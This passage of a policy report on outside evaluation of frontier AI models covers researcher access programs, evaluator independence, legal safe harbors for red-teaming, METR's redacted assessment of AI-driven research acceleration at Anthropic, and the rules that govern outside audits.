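| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits for 12 months | Public models only; quarterly review; usage policies apply |
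| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers at research institutions, especially in the life sciences | Up to $20,000 in credits for six months | Public models only; monthly review; usage policy applies |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academic faculty, staff and doctoral students in supported countries | Credits and higher rate limits | Monthly review; Google may withdraw access at its discretion |

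These sums pay for a lot of testing on a short multiple-choice test but not on the newest benchmarks. The cheapest GPT-6 Astra run that ARC Prize reported on ARC-AGI-3 cost $17,332, so OpenAI's maximum grant would have covered less than 6% of it. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers to submit a new application if they need more credits and to request higher rate limits separately.

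The terms also discourage some kinds of testing. Anthropic does not exempt researchers who deliberately try to break its safeguards, and its enforcement team may act against their accounts. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policies, and those who think it suspended them by mistake can appeal.

Both companies also give scientists free or discounted subscriptions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that OpenAI's offer started with 10,000 places, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted seats. These subscriptions are mainly for people who use AI in their own research, and a chat subscription is a poor substitute for an API when running a benchmark.

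Companies give deeper access to selected partners. Anthropic reserves non-public models for a "very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, but a preview is available through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions that have service agreements with the company. Even OpenAI's safety fellows, who get a stipend and mentoring from its staff, have no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. None of the three credit programs comes close to the full research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023.

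A newer experiment gives outsiders usage data instead of deeper access to a model. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers saw only aggregated categories, not the conversations themselves. METR is using the data to estimate how much time coding agents save people in real work, which benchmarks cannot measure directly. METR's estimates depend on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found a correlation. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

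## Who chooses the outside evaluators, and how independent are they?

The developer usually chooses the outside evaluators. Anyone who wants more than ordinary paid access to a closed model needs the developer's consent, so the developer largely decides who evaluates the model, what they can examine and for how long. Researchers who work without that consent can choose their own questions, but the developer can close their accounts.

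### What independence depends on

An evaluator's independence depends first on who selects it, because a company can pick one it expects to be lenient. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns of conflicts of interest when nobody independent selects the auditor. Payment from the company adds to the problem if the evaluator needs the next contract.

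An evaluator that selects and funds itself can still lack control over which questions it investigates. If the company can refuse particular requests, even an honest evaluation may cover only the subjects the company is comfortable with. Short deadlines also narrow the evaluation because they leave no time for new tests.

A company might be able to veto an evaluator's whole report, change its wording, or only remove confidential facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

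The last condition is what happens to an evaluator who displeases the company. This is the hardest for outsiders to check, because the report won't show whether an evaluator softened a finding to keep its access.

The table compares four common arrangements. It describes typical cases, and individual agreements differ.

| | Uninvited academics | Contracted evaluators | Government institutes | Nonprofits such as METR |
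|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The researchers themselves | The company | Institute and company, by agreement | Nonprofit and company, by agreement |
| Who pays? | Universities and grants, sometimes with company credits | The company | Taxpayers | Donors and governments; companies give free model use |
| Who sets the questions? | The researchers | Mostly the company | The institute, within the access it gets | The nonprofit, within the access it gets |
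| How long does it last? | As long as the account and the money do | As long as the contract does | Often days or weeks before a release | Weeks to months |
| Who controls publication? | The researchers | Usually the company | The institute, within confidentiality terms | The nonprofit, after the company's redactions |
| What does displeasing the company risk? | A suspended account or a lawsuit | The next contract | Early access to the next model | Access to the next model |

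The contractors who ran GPT-4's exams for OpenAI fit the second column, and their results appeared in OpenAI's own report.

The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. They don't need the companies' money, and they can draw on government specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. However, they rely on the companies' cooperation, and their governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries.

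METR relies on donations. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office, so it is more independent of companies than of governments.

Some evidence suggests that METR can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is a single case, and a less patient company might have reacted differently.

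Anthropic has also published a standard for choosing evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The requirements include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. These requirements are useful, but Anthropic still decides who meets them. Besides METR, the company works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

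### Should companies promise not to punish testers?

Academics who test models without the developer's invitation have the most freedom but the least protection. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models, such as work on jailbreaks. Users who break the terms can lose their accounts or face legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

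Midjourney, which makes an image generator, enforced its rules most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

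The threat of losing an account also affects research that companies never punish. Researchers would lose the account for all their other work too, so some choose milder topics or tell only close colleagues what they found. Others prefer open-weight models, which they can test on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from informal discussions among people who already do such research, and say the sample is skewed. It leaves out anyone deterred altogether, so it may understate the problem.

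"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. It would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

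A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse under their access keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep control of access but offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts they had wrongly suspended.

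One objection is that bad actors would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, not identity. A person who used a model to run a fraud would have broken the rules, and the company could still sue. This is convincing for the promise not to sue, because a court decides afterwards with the evidence available. It is less convincing for account suspensions. A company has to decide within hours whether a stream of questions about explosives comes from a researcher, and a wrong guess may do harm that no later ruling can undo. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from bad actors is the main difficulty. Approving researchers in advance handles this better than letting them appeal suspensions, though it gives the approving bodies some of the power that the proposal takes from companies.

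*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the idea by proposing standard reports for AI flaws, company disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs and include legal safe harbors, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. Shared infrastructure matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

AI companies have partly adopted the 2024 safe harbor proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety. The proposal describes the scope of that safe harbor as ambiguous, and also credits Cohere with having one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, which includes a promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who follow set rules. That promise is narrower than the proposal because it concerns the evaluation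 of severe risks. Anthropic's credit program for scientists still has no exemption for jailbreaking.

Safe harbors matter most for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the researcher has to ask for outputs that the company forbids. They matter less for ordinary capability tests, since a university that gives a model algebra problems doesn't break any usage policy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

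A nonprofit with a company's full cooperation faces different limits. The best-documented example is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check the results.

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. The data it received included metrics from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor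 received direct access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The public evidence came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analysis choices gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

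Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster.

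Earlier redactions had mattered much less to readers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, but METR's Lucas Sato wrote that this did not affect the conclusions. The difference probably comes from the depth of access, because an evaluator who sees a company's most valuable secrets will rely on them, and the company will want to keep them secret.

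The access still revealed a discrepancy that testing through an API could not have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded two. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

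METR did well on financial independence and time but worse on control of the questions. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model use, and its work lasted eleven weeks, far longer than most outside tests. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on that subject. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

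### Who may see the missing evidence?

On November 27, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but that the information was too sensitive to share. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee doing its job, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

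Byrne's argument is stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic says it worries that rivals could use the information, but members of Parliament do not train AI models. They could leak it, but so could METR's staff, and Anthropic judged that risk acceptable.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had already questioned this kind of bargain in September. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety, because companies do not make standardized, verifiable claims and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can vouch for private books because they agree on how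 to read them, but evaluators of AI risk do not yet have such agreement, so readers need to see the evidence as well as the evaluators' conclusions.

### Would the METR report have earned the old point?

METR would easily count as a third party under the transparency index's old question on third-party capabilities evaluation, but it is less clear that METR evaluated a model's capabilities. METR used benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic to estimate how fast a series of models was improving, whereas the index scored each company on a single flagship model. For that reason, a strict scorer would probably not award the point.

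The redactions would matter less than one might expect. The second condition was that the results be public, and METR published its estimate and the range around it. The scoring notes did not require the underlying evidence to be public.

The third condition would require Anthropic to disclose or cite the results in its own materials. A link in the documentation for its flagship model would be enough. White's letter repeats the main finding, but a letter to a parliamentary committee hardly counts as model documentation. Anthropic might therefore not have earned the point for eleven weeks of outside scrutiny, although OpenAI earned it with exam results from its own contractors.

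### What the rules require

Laws and pledges on outside evaluation use similar words for different activities. A capability test measures what a model can do, and a risk test assesses whether those capabilities could lead to serious harm. An audit of internal controls checks whether the company follows its own safety procedures, and an auditor could complete one without running a model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must outsiders evaluate? | What they would examine |
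|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | No, but developers of the most capable models must evaluate them | Severe risks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | Yes, with exceptions | Severe risks |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding law | No, but large developers must disclose their use of outsiders | Catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Yes | Mainly internal controls |
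| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, government evaluators | Not yet settled |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks. Longpre and colleagues quote a provision from a 2024 text of the Act about describing "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which would let a company do all the testing in-house. Companies that sign the code of practice go further and agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act but can show this in another way.

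California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, much as it can under the transparency index.

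Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, and the accord doesn't regulate how they select or pay them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

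The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). This would change who chooses the evaluators. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these measures requires an outsider to test a model's ordinary skills, such as mathematics or translation.

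### Should access be mandatory?

The argument for requiring outside evaluation by law is that a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic was unusually open with METR and still dropped a check and withheld most of the key evidence. A less open company can choose not to invite any evaluators, and may gain time on rivals that do. A legal duty would apply to all companies equally, and evaluators would no longer have to worry that a harsh report would keep them from being invited back.

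Opponents of compulsory audits can point to the security risks of deep access. There may also be too few qualified evaluators, and the EU code makes exceptions for this. Cotra's argument that evaluation methods are immature is another reason for caution, because a compulsory audit without agreed standards could give the public false confidence. Compulsion might also make companies less candid. METR got more from Anthropic than it had expected, including time with researchers who could explain the numbers, whereas a company under legal orders might hand over only what the law requires.

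Government evaluators would not be fully independent either. An official inside a company answers to an administration that may want the company to succeed, or may be in a dispute with it. It would help if the law guaranteed evaluators access but a body outside both the company and the administration chose them.

The case for a mandate is strongest for evidence that only the company holds, such as the results METR saw but could not publish, and weakest for ordinary capability benchmarks, which outsiders can already run through a public API. A law could require companies to show the evidence only they hold to a public body confidentially, which would address most of the commercial objection.
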